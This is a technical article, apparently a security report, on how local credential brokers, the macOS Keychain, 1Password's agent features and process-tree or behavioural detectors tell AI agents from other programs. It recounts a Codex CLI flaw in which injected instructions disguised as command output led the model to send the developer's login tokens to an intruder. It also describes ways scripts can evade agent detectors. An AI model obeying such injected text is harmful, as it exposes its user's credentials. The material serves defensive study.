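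A pidfd doesn't help with the second condition, because a Unix process can replace its own program and remain the same process. In an attack described on a Fedora mailing list, an impostor could connect and make a copy of itself that keeps the connection, after which the original process switches to running the trusted program. When the broker looks up the executable, it finds the trusted program, although the copy is sending the requests. Sam Varshavchik, who had proposed the check, suggested that the service make the peer send its credentials again afterward. A macOS audit token exposes the change because its version number is different. Windows processes keep the same main executable until they end, so the problem mostly concerns Unix systems.

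The file can also change. An attacker could start a malicious program from the agent's usual path, then put the genuine agent back before the broker checks. A broker that verifies whatever file is now at that path would approve the malicious process. The file can also change innocently, when an agent updates itself while running. Linux provides a link from each process to the file it is actually running, even if somebody has since replaced or deleted the file at the original path. macOS keeps a record of the running code's signature and can detect that the file on disk no longer matches. Windows prevents users from overwriting a running executable, but they can rename it and put another file in its place, so a path is weak evidence there too.

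| What the broker uses | Identifies the account | Survives PID reuse | Detects that the process has switched programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux SO_PEERCRED | Yes | No | No |
| Linux pidfd of the peer | Yes, together with SO_PEERCRED | Yes | No |
| macOS peer PID | Only through a further lookup | No | No |
| macOS audit token | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Windows client process ID | Only through the process's token | Only while the broker holds an open handle | Does not arise |

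Eric Biederman, a Linux kernel developer, doubted that fixing PID reuse would be enough. Replying to a developer of Wayland, the Linux display system, who had asked for what became SO_PEERPIDFD, he pointed out that even without a race, a process can change its executable link to point to another file (Biederman, 2020, *Re: SO_PEERCRED and pidfd*). He wanted to see a case in which it made sense to trust a PID at all. His alternative was to hand out trusted connections at the beginning, and he wasn't certain that anything much better existed. For example, a launcher could start the agent with a connection to the broker already open, so the broker would never have to work out who was calling.

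That design shares a weakness with every check made when a connection opens. A process can pass an open connection to another process, and programs it starts may inherit one. If an agent's client lets the shells it starts inherit its connection, the broker will treat their requests as the agent's. Most modern programming languages prevent this inheritance by default, but the broker can't check whether the client prevented it.

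### The client has to check the server

Even when a broker checks its clients perfectly, those checks don't protect the clients from connecting to a fake broker. If a malicious program claims the name of the broker's socket or pipe before the real broker starts, clients will connect to the malicious program instead. They may send it secrets, and an agent may act on its replies.

A client can use the same primitives to check the broker. Bernstein defined the peer's IDs as those recorded when it connected or began to listen, so a client can check the account that opened the socket. Microsoft's *GetNamedPipeServerProcessId function (winbase.h)* documents a call that gives a client the server's process ID. If the broker runs under an administrative account and keeps its socket in a folder that ordinary users can't write to, checking the account is enough. If it runs under the developer's own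 account, the client needs the full check, because an impostor would have the right user ID too.

On Windows, a pipe server may also be able to act with the client's rights. Tailscale's client lets the server identify the caller but not act as the caller.

### How another user could take over Codex CLI's output

In 2026 researchers at the security company Cymulate reported a flaw in OpenAI's Codex CLI in which the agent failed to check the program at the other end of a local connection. Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* explains that the sandbox was meant to help Windows users, who otherwise had to approve nearly every command or let Codex run all of them unrestricted. InfoQ (2026) describes the later design, in which commands run under separate local accounts with restricted tokens. OpenAI's description of the code change *windows-sandbox* explains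 that, because the main Codex program stays under the developer's account, it needs a helper process on the other side and a channel to carry commands and their output.

Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber (2026) describe that channel in *The Pipe That Trusted Everyone*. For each command, the main program created three named pipes, for input, output and errors, and then started the helper, which connected to them as a client. The access-control list on the pipes gave full control to Everyone, the Windows group that covers every account on the machine. Each pipe accepted a single connection, and Codex didn't check who had made it.

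Another user of the machine could therefore connect to the pipe in the short interval before the helper did. The helper would find the pipe busy, and Codex would pass whatever the intruder wrote to the model as the output of the command. Kalendarov and colleagues used this to send a false error message containing instructions. The model followed them, running a command that read the developer's OpenAI login tokens and sent them to the intruder. The sandbox didn't stop the transfer because its restricted token still permitted writing to anything open to Everyone. The intruder could use one of the stolen login tokens to obtain new ones long after the session ended.

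The intruder needed only a standard account on the same machine, and the developer had to run at least one command through Codex. Cymulate's *OpenAI Codex CLI Named Pipe Vulnerability* lists terminal servers, virtual desktops and other shared Windows machines as at risk. The researchers rated the flaw 8.5 out of 10 on CVSS 3.1, a standard severity scale. The individual ratings they list give 8.2 under the standard formula, but both scores count as High.

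They reported the flaw on 18 February 2026, and OpenAI released the fix on 24 April. The fix limits the pipes to the sandbox account and verifies that the connected client is the exact helper process that Codex started. The account limit alone would presumably still have admitted any other program under that account, such as one left running by an earlier command. The process check is simpler than the one a credential broker needs, because Codex only has to match the client to a process it started and doesn't have to establish what program that process is running or who published it.

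The attacker here used another account on a shared machine, which is much easier to defend against than a program under the developer's own account. Windows is designed to separate accounts, and a correct access-control list would have kept the intruder out before any peer check. A malicious package script in the developer's session wouldn't have needed the pipe, because the account rule would have let it read the login tokens from a file in the developer's profile. The fix protects a developer from a colleague on the same build server, but it doesn't protect the tokens from the developer's other programs.

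### From user IDs to file hashes

*suve* (2026) documents a small tool for editing secrets stored with Amazon's cloud service. A background process holds the user's unapplied changes in memory. In January 2026 the tool's developer, mpyw (2026), added a peer check to that process. On Linux and macOS, the process compares the peer's user ID with its own. On Windows, its type of socket provides no peer credentials, so it relies on the socket's access-control list.

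The check stops after step 2. It refuses other accounts and admits every same-user process, including an agent, the agent's scripts and a malicious install script. This is a common choice. Programs that hold SSH keys in memory for a user rely on the same boundary. It is also consistent with the rest of suve, which can read the user's Amazon credentials from an ordinary file. A malicious program under the account could skip the background process and use those credentials directly, so a stricter check would add little unless the credentials were also moved out of that file.

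SPIRE is a more ambitious system. It gives programs on servers short-lived credentials so that they don't need stored passwords. Its users call such a program a workload, and the process of establishing which workload is asking is workload attestation. Unit 42, a research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes how it works. The workload connects to a local SPIRE service over a Unix socket. The service gets the caller's PID and passes it to plugins, which collect facts called selectors. An administrator has already registered the selectors that each identity requires. SPIRE issues an identity when

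selectors required for the identity ⊆ selectors collected from the caller

so the caller must have every required selector and may have others.

According to its documentation, *Agent plugin*, SPIRE's Unix plugin collects only the user and groups by default. If an administrator turns on path discovery, the plugin also reports the executable's path and SHA-256 hash. Suppose a developer's user ID is 1000. With the default setting, an identity that requires user 1000 is available to every program the developer runs, just as suve's secrets are. With path discovery on, the identity can also require the agent's path and a particular hash, which makes it available only to that build of the agent.

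Under the stricter setting, SPIRE has to run as root (the Unix administrative account) or as the same user as the caller, because it needs permission to read the caller's executable link. On a laptop, root is the better choice, since a SPIRE service under the developer's account would be exposed to the developer's other programs. Hashing also takes time, and according to the documentation, a malicious workload could tie up the service by making it hash large files. An administrator can set a size limit, but many processes with smaller executables could have the same effect. Hash rules also have the same drawbacks here as in an allowlist.

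SPIRE also defends against PID reuse. According to a post on DEV Community, it takes the PID from the kernel at connection and immediately opens a file descriptor to track the process. This considerably shortens the time in which the PID could be reused, but D-Bus's caution about descriptors opened from a bare PID seems to apply here too, despite the post's claim that the method completely prevents reuse attacks.

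If path discovery is on and SPIRE can't find the path, it refuses to issue an identity. Since version 0.9.0, Thrum has identified a caller by getting its PID from the kernel, finding the process's working directory, and matching that directory to a registered agent. Unlike SPIRE, Thrum falls back on the name the client gives if it can't complete the lookup, for instance because a short-lived process has already exited.

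A client can influence Thrum's lookup, although Thrum's documentation says it can't, because a process chooses its own working folder. The same documentation advises people whose scripts Thrum rejects to run them from the agent's folder, and a malicious script could do the same. The check still prevents one agent from posting under another's name by mistake.

Other services rely on a label that the caller can't easily change. Snap is a packaging system that runs Linux applications in a sandbox. Snapcraft's *API Authentication and Authorization* explains that Snap's background service recognises these applications by using the caller's PID to look up its cgroup, a group of processes that the kernel tracks together. New processes join their parent's group, so the label can cover scripts as well as the program that started them. Snapcraft says the sandbox prevents an application from moving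 to another group, but doesn't make that claim about the user's other software. If an administrator has set up a system that assigns security labels, Linux can also return the peer's label through an option that Arch Linux's *SO_PEERSEC* documents.

Labels are reliable only if the attacker lacks the rights to change them. Unit 42 used root access to place a process in an imitation of another workload's cgroup, and SPIRE gave the process that workload's identity. An attacker with root can defeat every check in this section, but malicious code in the user's session normally starts without root.

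### What a broker can tell about the five callers

Suppose a broker running under an administrative account now holds the developer's cloud key, and the ordinary file that used to hold it is gone. The agent is a signed native program. The broker either checks only the user ID or performs all six steps and requires the connecting program to be signed by the agent's publisher.

| Caller | Process that connects | User-ID check | Full check requiring the agent's signature |
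|---|---|---|---|
| Person at a terminal | The cloud provider's tool | Admits | Refuses |
| Signed agent | The agent's client | Admits | Admits |
| Script the agent started | Node.js | Admits | Refuses |
| Malicious install script | Node.js | Admits | Refuses |
| Malicious script working through the agent | The agent's client | Admits | Admits |

The full check improves on the file because the broker can give the agent its own weaker key, and the malicious install script can no longer get a key just by requesting one. But under this rule the broker also refuses the person, who needs the strong key. A second rule that admits the cloud provider's tool would fix that, but it would also let the agent and both scripts use the strong key, because they can start the tool too. To tell these requests apart, the broker would have to examine what started the tool.

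An attacker running under the same user account may also be able to insert code into an approved program while it runs. The fifth caller does not need to do this, because its request comes from the genuine agent and passes all six steps.

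## Secret stores that release credentials to named programs

macOS already includes something close to the credential broker in the last example. The Keychain is an encrypted store for passwords, keys and tokens, and each item in it has an access-control list of the programs that may read it. The access-control list on a Windows file refers to accounts, so it treats all of a user's programs alike. A Keychain list can admit one of them and hold back the rest.

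### How a Keychain item gets its list

The program that creates an item normally becomes the first entry on its list. According to the macOS manual, quoted in *Skipping the lock*, a 2026 study by the security company Silverfort of how Claude Code stores its login, the creator is "trusted to access its data without warning" unless it specifies an empty list. The creator can also add other programs or open the item to all of them. macOS also assigns the item a partition, a broader group that a program must belong to in order to read the item. One partition covers Apple's command-line tools, and others each cover a single developer team's programs.

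In simplified form:

release without a prompt = Keychain is unlocked AND requester is on the list AND requester is in the partition

The first condition rarely blocks a request, because the login Keychain normally unlocks when the user signs in. If the requester fails either of the other conditions, macOS shows a prompt that names the requester and asks for the user's login password. The user can refuse, allow the request once or choose Always Allow, which adds the requester to the list.

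macOS recognises listed programs by their code signatures, so an app should keep its access after an update. It doesn't always work that way. In *Repeated login Keychain prompts and securityd crash after app upgrade on macOS*, a developer on Apple's forum describes prompts that kept returning on macOS 26.6 after users upgraded an app. A clean reinstallation stopped them, and so did adding the app to the item's list by hand. The developer had not found the cause.

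Interpreters are a problem here too. If a Python script creates an item, the program on the list is the copy of Python that ran it, so any other script that runs on that copy can read the item. A second copy of Python on the same Mac may need the user's permission.

### What Silverfort found in Claude Code

Claude Code stays signed in to the user's Anthropic account by storing two tokens. The access token authorises requests for a short time. The refresh token obtains new access tokens, so anyone who holds it has lasting access to the account. The same record holds the tokens for any MCP servers the user has connected, which may give access to an employer's code or internal documents.

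On Linux and Windows, Claude Code keeps this record in an unencrypted file. On Linux, permission bits restrict the file to its owner, and on Windows it inherits the protection of the user's profile folder. These protections stop other people from reading the file, but the user's other programs can still read it.

On macOS, Claude Code stores the record in the Keychain. Silverfort tested version 2.1.185 and found that Claude Code created the item by running a general-purpose command-line tool that Apple supplies with macOS. Claude Code passed no instructions about access, so by default the access list contained only Apple's tool. The partition was also the one for Apple's tools. This makes the tool a confused deputy. Any program under the account can start it and have it read the item, and the Keychain releases the tokens without a prompt because the tool is on the list.

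Claude Desktop, Anthropic's app for the same computers, instead keeps its tokens encrypted in an ordinary file and stores only the encryption key in the Keychain. A thief who copies the file without the key can't read the tokens. The key's access list contains only the signed Claude app, and its partition is limited to Anthropic's developer team. When Silverfort requested the key through Apple's tool, macOS asked twice for the login password.

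The command-line client also has a suitable signature, according to Silverfort, and could tie its Keychain item to that signature by calling the Keychain's programming interface directly. In older installations that ran under Node.js, the running program was Node.js itself, so tying the item to it would have given every other Node.js script access.

Silverfort did not retest other versions, though it thinks they very likely behave the same way. The source code of *ai-usagebar 0.6.0* supports the finding. This unrelated utility, which displays how much of an AI subscription someone has used, reads Claude Code's tokens from the same Keychain item through the same Apple tool. According to the code comments, using the tool avoids adding a library that only macOS needs.

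On some Macs, reading this item triggers a prompt. *Claude Code Keychain Prompt Keeps Reappearing on macOS (ACL Invalidation)* (2026), a page in a personal troubleshooting wiki, describes a prompt that returns even after the user chooses Always Allow. The prompt names Apple's tool as the requester, so the user can't tell from that name which program started the tool. Approval also covers every program that starts the tool later.

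Silverfort argues that the plain files on Linux and Windows are safer in one respect, because security products can watch a known file and raise an alarm when anything other than Claude Code opens it. This helps a company that has such a product and someone to read the alarms. Silverfort also notes that a setting can move the file, so a rule that watches the usual location would miss it. On a developer's own laptop, a malicious script can read the file on Linux or Windows as quietly as it can read the Keychain item on a Mac, so the Mac version loses the advantage the Keychain should have given it.

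Some companies run the Claude apps gateway, a server between Claude Code and the model. Developers sign in with their company accounts for sessions of about an hour, and the company's main key stays off their laptops. Silverfort set up a gateway and repeated the theft. The laptop still held a refresh credential in the same Keychain item, which a thief could use to start new sessions until the company disabled the account. The thief would also need access to the company's private network, which malicious code on an employee's laptop often has.

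### Whether the lock would matter

Silverfort reported all but the gateway test to Anthropic on 25 June 2026, and Anthropic closed the report 19 minutes later as out of scope. By Silverfort's account, Anthropic's reason was that it fully trusts processes under the same user account, so a separate access list for each program adds no meaningful boundary. Silverfort asked for another review on 2 July. Anthropic kept its classification but said on 24 July that it was tracking a tighter access list as extra hardening worth doing. By then Anthropic had read the draft and asked for no factual corrections. Silverfort also calls the problem a design flaw rather than a vulnerability, but it objects that credential thieves work by running code under the user's account, through an infostealer (malware that collects saved passwords and tokens), a malicious install script or a hostile editor extension.

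Anthropic's view of the boundary is common. Microsoft doesn't promise to isolate one of a user's ordinary programs from another either. The practical reason, according to Expert Insights' *Disputed Research Suggests Claude Code CLI Leaks Credentials On macOS* (2026), is that malicious code running as the user could wait until the agent uses the token, or capture the password the user types into a prompt. The code may not even need the token, since it can start the genuine agent and have it do the work.

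These routes, however, take longer than a single read, and they don't all give the thief the same access. A thief who copies the refresh token needs a moment on the laptop and can then use the account from anywhere, while one who works through the agent has to keep malicious code running on the laptop and loses access when the owner removes it. Expert Insights similarly considers scripts that run once and take whatever they find to be the most common kind of credential theft, and the kind that a Keychain prompt would stop. The copied token eventually expires. In the changelog entry for 4 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) added a display of the date on which a stored sign-in ends and, for one way of running Claude Code, a warning that begins ten days before, which is still plenty of time for a thief.

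Silverfort's argument also leaves out how users respond to prompts. Thieves often run code as the user, so protection from same-user code would be valuable, but a prompt provides it only if the user refuses malicious requests. If an install script triggers the prompt while a developer is working with Claude Code, a request to read Claude's credentials looks reasonable, and a developer who has clicked through the same prompt all week will probably approve it.

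A deterrent can be worth having even if it stops only some attacks. Expert Insights also sees a contradiction in Anthropic planning to tighten an access list that supposedly adds nothing, but there is none if the tighter list is meant as a deterrent rather than a security boundary.

Anthropic's classification is defensible on those terms, and Silverfort is also right that the item is easier to read than it needs to be. A fix would take little work because Claude Desktop already contains the better design, but it would cause utilities such as ai-usagebar to trigger prompts.

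It is unclear whether the fix has shipped. Anthropic's listed additions and changes for 30 October to 10 November 2026 include no change to the Keychain item. But an earlier release may have contained the fix, and the changelog collapses its long lists of bug fixes.

### Chrome's attempt on Windows

Google has tried the same kind of restriction on a much larger scale. Browsers store session cookies, small pieces of data that keep a person signed in to a website, and a thief who copies one can often use the account without a password or a second factor. On Windows, Chrome used to encrypt its cookies only with the Data Protection API, a Windows service that ties encrypted data to the user's account. Other users couldn't decrypt the cookies, but any program running as the same user could use the service to decrypt them.

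In July 2024, Google (2024) announced app-bound encryption, beginning with cookies in Chrome 127. It relies on a service that runs with system privileges, above the user's own. When Chrome encrypts something, the service includes Chrome's identity in the encrypted data. When a program later asks for decryption, the service checks that program against the stored identity:

decrypt = identity of the requester matches the identity in the encrypted data

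Google compares this to the Keychain. A Keychain refusal can lead to a prompt, which the user may approve, whereas here the request fails without a prompt and Chrome records the failure in the Windows event log. The design also binds the encryption key to the machine, so it doesn't work properly for companies whose employees move one Chrome profile between computers.

An infostealer running as the user could no longer get the cookies with a simple request. According to Google, it now had to gain system privileges or inject code into Chrome, and security software is more likely to notice either. Google expected the most benefit in companies where employees can't run downloaded files as administrators. It said it aimed to make theft more difficult and more conspicuous, and it invited outside researchers to help with any bypasses.

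By late September 2024, about two months after the announcement, sellers of several infostealers were advertising versions that they said could collect Chrome's cookies again. Advertisements are poor evidence of how well malware works, but their timing suggests that this kind of protection delays professional thieves for weeks or months. It can still stop old or carelessly written malware, and it gives defenders a clearer signal to look for.

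Google was also working on a protection that doesn't depend on keeping the cookie secret. Particle's *Google Rolls Out Hardware-Bound Cookie Protection in Chrome for Windows* reports that this feature, Device Bound Session Credentials, is part of Chrome 146 for Windows, with macOS to follow. The feature ties each login to a key in the computer's security chip, and the browser must prove it has the key before the website renews the session. A cookie copied to another computer therefore stops working once it needs renewal. Websites have to add support, so many logins won't benefit at first. Google had already mentioned the feature in its 2024 announcement, so it wasn't simply a response to the bypasses.

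The same idea would address much of Silverfort's complaint. If Anthropic tied the refresh token to a key that can't leave the laptop, a malicious script could still copy the token, but nobody could use it on another machine.

### Brokers that use the credential themselves

A credential broker can do something similar for passwords and keys that aren't tied to a chip. Some brokers hand over the credential. For example, Credential Broker, which the password manager company 1Password sells to companies, releases an approved credential or token to a trusted requester, who can then save it, print it or send it elsewhere. Other brokers keep the credential and sign in on the requester's behalf, and 1Password now offers this for AI agents.

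Its integration with Claude came out in July 2026 and ran only on Macs, according to MacRumors' *1Password for Claude Lets AI Log In Without Seeing Your Passwords* (2026). The documentation from 1Password describes how it works:

1. Claude's desktop app asks to pair with the 1Password app. 1Password checks that the app has a valid signature, is on a list of approved partners and comes from Anthropic's developer team, and then asks the user to confirm.
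2. For each new agent session, Claude supplies an identifier and 1Password issues keys for that session. Every later request must prove possession of those keys.
3. The agent names the website it wants to sign in to and may add a reason. 1Password treats both as unverified claims.
4. The user sees the request, then chooses a saved login or refuses.
5. 1Password's browser extension fills in the login, but only on a page that matches the website saved with it, and submits the form. The agent stops reading the page in the meantime. If the submission fails, the extension clears the fields before the agent resumes.

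The agent learns the login's title, username and websites, and whether the sign-in worked. It never receives the password.

1Password's browser extension normally suggests saved logins on a page. An agent using the same browser as the person could accept a suggestion by clicking it, so 1Password also removes its suggestions and notifications from any tab that an agent controls.

On 22 October 2026, 1Password (2026) announced a broader product, 1Password for Agents, with partners that include Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI. When an agent reaches a sign-in form, it identifies itself with its own digital key, the person approves on their own device, and 1Password fills in the form. The product page lists two agents, Meta's Muse and Grok Bot, as rolling out over the following days, and has a waiting list for users of other agents.

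### What a broker still has to decide

Even if the agent never sees the password, the broker still has to identify which program is asking for it. For Claude on a Mac, 1Password relies on the code signature at pairing and on session keys afterwards. It also trusts the Claude app to report accurately which agent session a request belongs to. In the October product, the agent's own key serves as its identity. That presumably suits agents on a provider's servers, where there is no local process for 1Password to inspect. For an agent on the user's laptop, a key is good evidence of identity only if other programs under the account can't read or use it. The announcement doesn't explain where such an agent would keep its key.

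1Password's list of accepted risks for the Claude version includes an attacker with "administrative or same-user code execution", who can interfere with the protections. Anthropic took much the same position when it closed Silverfort's report.

The broker also has to decide whether the user wants this particular request. 1Password leaves that decision to the user. *How AI agents can log in without seeing your passwords*, a developer's blog post, notes that every fill needs a human tap, so an agent that needs a login can't work unattended overnight. The October product page says that the frequency of approval may vary by integration. AgentPass, a product from another security company, Hypr, asks less often. Biometric Update's *Hypr and Proof bring human authorization controls to AI agent workflows* describes a gateway that keeps a company's credentials, gives agents short-lived tokens for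 particular tools, and asks a supervisor to approve sensitive operations with a passkey. With fewer prompts, each one may get more attention, but someone has to define in advance which operations are sensitive.

Approval covers only the sign-in. 1Password warns that an agent may see information and take actions in the account after signing in, and leaves control of the agent's behaviour there to the agent's maker and the website.

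Cloud keys are harder to protect in this way than website logins, because command-line tools and scripts generally expect to receive the key. According to the same blog post, developers can give a coding agent such keys through a different 1Password product, which supplies them to scripts through a file or when a command starts. Culea (2026) proposes an alternative in *Delegated authority, running locally*, a design published by 1Password. A trusted local app would verify the agent's signature on every request and issue the agent an identity token that lasts at most ten minutes. A server would combine that token with proof that the person had signed in, and issue an access token naming both the person and the agent. A separate gateway would attach the access token to outgoing requests, so that the model never sees it.

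A token that names both the person and the agent would give services outside the laptop a record of which agent acted for whom, which the account rule can't provide. Culea also wants local agents to have no refresh tokens, so that a stolen access token would work for only about 15 minutes, and a token for a single action for about a minute. Culea concedes that a program under the same account could still copy a token from memory while it is valid, and that a code signature is weaker evidence than proof from hardware. The design is also largely a plan. 1Password has built the signature check, the approvals, the short-lived grants and the log, but not the tokens with both names.

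### Which of the five callers get the key

Suppose the developer's cloud key is in one of three places. The first is a Keychain item that Apple's tool created, as in Claude Code 2.1.185. The second is a Keychain item tied to the agent's own signature. The third is a broker that accepts requests only from the signed agent, asks the person each time and uses the key without releasing it.

| Caller | Item created by Apple's tool | Item tied to the agent | Broker that uses the key |
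|---|---|---|---|
| Person at a terminal | Can read it silently | Prompt | Refuses the cloud tool |
| Signed agent | Can read it silently | Reads it silently | Acts if the person approves |
| Script the agent started | Can read it silently | Prompt | Refuses |
| Malicious install script | Can read it silently | Prompt | Refuses |
| Malicious script working through the agent | Can read it silently | The agent reads it silently | Acts if the person approves |

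The first arrangement protects credentials from programs in the user's session no better than a file does. The second separates the signed agent from both scripts, as long as the user answers the prompts carefully. If the user chose Always Allow for Node.js even once, both the agent's script and the malicious one would get access to the credential. The same choice for the cloud provider's tool would give access to every program that can start it.

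Of the three, only the broker keeps the key itself from the malicious script when the script works through the agent. But the broker can't detect the script. Its prompt correctly names the agent, and the reason it displays may have come from the script. If the person approves, the script gets the action it wanted, but it needs another approval for the next one.

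## Recognising agents by parent process, network traffic and behaviour

A broker that examines only the cloud provider's command-line tool can't tell whether a person or an agent started it. An ancestry check looks for an agent among the requesting process's parent, grandparent and earlier ancestors. An observer can also watch what a program does on the machine and which services it contacts. Neither method requires the requesting program to be signed, so both can cover the scripts and interpreters that allowlists handle badly.

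### How NoxKey looks for an agent

NoxKey is a macOS app that keeps a developer's secrets in the Keychain and releases them on request. Agents can contact it through an MCP server, and those requests identify the tool that made them. A build script or a command typed in a shell contacts the app over a Unix socket instead, without any such label. NoxKey's *How We Built Process-Tree Agent Detection* describes how the app handles these requests:

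1. It gets the caller's PID from the kernel.
2. It reads the name of the program that process is running and looks for any of nine words in it, among them "claude", "codex", "cursor" and "copilot".
3. If it finds none, it moves to the parent process and looks again.
4. It stops at the first match, at process 1 (the system process from which the others descend) or after 20 steps.

The rule is therefore:

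agent = the caller or one of its ancestors has a listed word in its name

human = everything else

Suppose Claude Code runs a deployment script that needs a payment key. NoxKey traces the script's parent processes through the shell to a process named "claude", so it treats the request as an agent's. If the developer runs the same script from Terminal, the chain runs from the script through the shell and Terminal to process 1, and NoxKey treats the request as a person's. In NoxKey's own measurements over 500 calls, the check took 0.8 milliseconds on average.

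NoxKey gives recognised agents the secrets they need, but does not print a secret for them or export secrets in bulk. Instead, it gives the agent the location of a short script that loads the secret into the agent's shell environment and then deletes itself. This keeps the secret out of the agent's conversation, which goes to the model provider, unless the agent later runs a command that displays the variable. The restriction is better at preventing accidental exposure than at stopping an agent that tries to read the secret.

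Checking parent processes works well for a cooperative agent. Agent makers have little reason to hide their agents, since a recognised agent still gets a usable secret, and users rarely rename programs. Unlike a check of the agent's code signature, this check also covers a script that the model has just written, because the script descends from the agent.

### When the chain gives the wrong answer

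Unlike an allowlist, NoxKey's list contains the programs to restrict. If NoxKey fails to recognise an agent, it gives that agent the less restrictive treatment meant for a person.

A list of agent names can miss well-known products as well as obscure ones. Google's Gemini CLI is not among the nine names in NoxKey's post, and a home-made agent won't be on anyone's list. An agent run by an interpreter may appear under the interpreter's name. NoxKey acknowledges that it treats unknown agents as human callers and says it updates its list with each release. It also claims to catch 95% of real-world agent access, but it doesn't explain how it got that figure.

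Renaming an agent has the same effect. According to NoxKey, it looks up the process names itself and never asks the caller to identify itself. That stops a caller from claiming to be human. But the kernel returns whatever name the program file had, and any program under the account can run a copy of an agent under another name. Checking each ancestor's signature instead of its name would recognise a renamed copy of a signed agent, but not a renamed script.

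The agent can also disappear from the chain. When a Unix process ends, its surviving children get a new parent, usually process 1, so a walk up the chain ends without finding the agent. This happens in ordinary use, for instance when an agent leaves a server running in the background and exits. Jobs that the agent schedules have the same problem, because the system starts them.

Canale and Soulis built a detector as part of their study of unapproved agents. A coding agent was running their experiments, and the detector attributed a test MCP server to that agent. The attribution was correct but made the measurement useless. They solved this by starting every test through a launcher that exited immediately, which left the test processes without a running ancestor. A malicious program could break the chain of parent processes in the same way, without administrator rights.

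NoxKey would presumably also mistake some people for agents. Two of the nine names, Cursor and Windsurf, belong to code editors with built-in terminals, and a command that a person types in one of these terminals has the editor as an ancestor process.

A stricter service could treat every caller as an agent until a person proves they are present. NoxKey uses Touch ID, but one touch can open a session of several hours for the process tree that requested it. NoxKey records the process's start time along with its PID, so a later process with the same PID can't take over the session. A malicious install script running inside the same process tree could presumably still use the session.

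### Why behaviour alone is not enough

A detector that recognised agents by their behaviour would not need a list of names. An agent typically keeps a connection to a remote service and runs commands between messages, which sounds distinctive. Canale and Soulis argue that it isn't distinctive enough. They describe a running program p by two sets of observable features:

x(p) = (β(p), ι(p))

Here β(p) is the program's behaviour, which covers the shape of its process tree, the kinds of program in it, and the number, timing and volume of its connections. The other part, ι(p), covers identities, such as the names of the product, its publisher and the remote service. Generic names like Python count as behaviour, because they indicate what kind of program is running rather than which product.

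Two programs a and b are behavioural twins if β(a) = β(b) but ι(a) ≠ ι(b). Let f be any detector that uses only β. Then

β(a) = β(b) ⇒ f(a) = f(b)

If an agent a and a non-agent program b produce the same observations, a detector either misses a or wrongly flags b. Canale and Soulis rightly call this trivial. Its importance depends on whether real machines run other programs whose observations match those of agents exactly or nearly so.

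It is easy to construct an ordinary program that behaves like an agent. A script that repeatedly contacts a model and passes commands to a shell becomes an ordinary automation script with the same behaviour if it contacts a package index instead. Everyday developer tools also behave much like agents. A package manager downloads files over encrypted connections and runs install scripts in a shell, and an editor with a built-in terminal routinely does something similar.

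A connection to a model service shows that a program uses a model, but it isn't enough to identify an agent, because a chat program makes the same connection without ever running a command. Canale and Soulis therefore look for evidence of both identity and behaviour.

### Six layers of evidence

Their open-source program, Agent Detector, runs on Windows and is meant to scan each company laptop once an hour. It uses six layers of evidence. The table compares its findings for Claude Code on the study laptop with those for a short home-made Python agent.

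| Layer | Examples of evidence | Claude Code | Home-made agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software identity | Name, path, publisher | Recognised by its install path | Only Python |
| Runtime structure | Command line, parent and child processes | Runs shells | Runs a shell |
| Network | Connections, remote service, local ports | Connected to Anthropic | Connected to Anthropic |
| Installation | Installed programs, packages, editor extensions | Extension, package and launcher | None |
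| Configuration | Settings folders, MCP servers, model addresses | Settings and data folders | None |
| History | Traces of earlier runs | Recent activity | None |

The commercial agent would be hard to overlook because it can be detected at several layers, even when it isn't running. The only traces of the home-made agent were a network connection and a shell.

Windows lists which process owns each network connection and the numerical address at the other end, but not the name of the service. Agent Detector identifies the service in two ways. A few providers, including Anthropic, publish address ranges reserved for their own service, so it checks the address against those ranges. For other providers, it looks in the DNS cache, where Windows briefly stores the addresses of names that programs have looked up, and compares the names with a catalogue of 184 entries for AI services.

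It reports a probable agent when

the process is connected to a model service AND a shell or interpreter is among its children or grandchildren

Other rules cover local models, MCP servers, automated browsers, and settings that redirect an agent to an unfamiliar service. Agent Detector doesn't read prompts or block anything. It shows the user a notice and records that the user accepted it. Canale and Soulis concede that this record doesn't prove a person read the notice, because any process running as the user could write the same entry.

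### What the bench measured

To compare methods, Canale and Soulis built 12 synthetic agents, 3 AI components that are not agents by themselves (such as an MCP server running alone) and 9 harmless workloads. They ran the whole set five times on one laptop with ordinary user rights and five times as administrator. Most of the agents contacted a real AI service every five seconds with an invalid key and sent harmless commands to a shell they kept open. Three of the harmless workloads ran the same scripts as agents but contacted two package indexes and a Microsoft service instead. Five others were developer tasks such as installing a package or building a program. The last was a loop of version-control commands that inherited a setting containing the address of an AI service.

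They tested three simpler detectors alongside their own. One looked for known program names. The second flagged any interpreter with an encrypted web connection and a shell among its descendants, and the third applied the same test to every program. These are the results with ordinary user rights, counting an outcome if it occurred in most of the five runs:

| Detector | Agents found, of 12 | Harmless workloads flagged, of 9 | Precision | Recall |
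|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known names | 0 | 0 | Undefined | 0.00 |
| Interpreter, connection and shell | 9 | 4 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Any program, connection and shell | 10 | 4 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Precision is the share of flagged programs that were agents. The second detector flagged 9 agents and 4 other programs, so its precision is 9 / (9 + 4) = 0.69. Recall is the share of agents that were flagged.

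Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins and a package installation. Both missed an agent that used a local model and another that controlled a browser instead of a shell. The interpreter rule also missed an agent whose copy of Node.js had been renamed. Elsewhere on the laptop, the broader rule flagged the VS Code editor and Windows Explorer. It also correctly flagged Claude Code, but for the same reason it flagged the other two.

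Agent Detector's perfect score overstates its reliability. It found two of the twelve agents in only three of the five runs, and it found 11 of the 12 in the administrator runs. Because there were so few cases, the 95% confidence intervals for its precision and recall both run from 0.74 to 1.00.

The table leaves out three further tests of known limits, all of which Agent Detector failed. It missed an agent that ran for five seconds and exited before the scan. It missed another that reached its model through a relay, an intermediate server that wasn't in the catalogue and whose address appeared only in the agent's script. It also missed an agent inside WSL 2, the Linux virtual machine that comes with Windows, because Windows doesn't list the processes inside. The behavioural rules flagged the agent that used the relay, but they would have flagged its harmless twin as well.

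A scan at the wrong moment can miss even an agent that the method can recognise. One synthetic agent closed its connection after each call and started a new shell for each command. In a separate trial, Agent Detector reported this agent in 15 of 40 scans run at random moments (38%). Another experiment followed agents that kept one connection open to a provider without its own address range. Agent Detector could identify the provider only until its name expired from the DNS cache, which took at most five minutes, and at most one minute for OpenAI. An hourly scan would usually miss such an agent.

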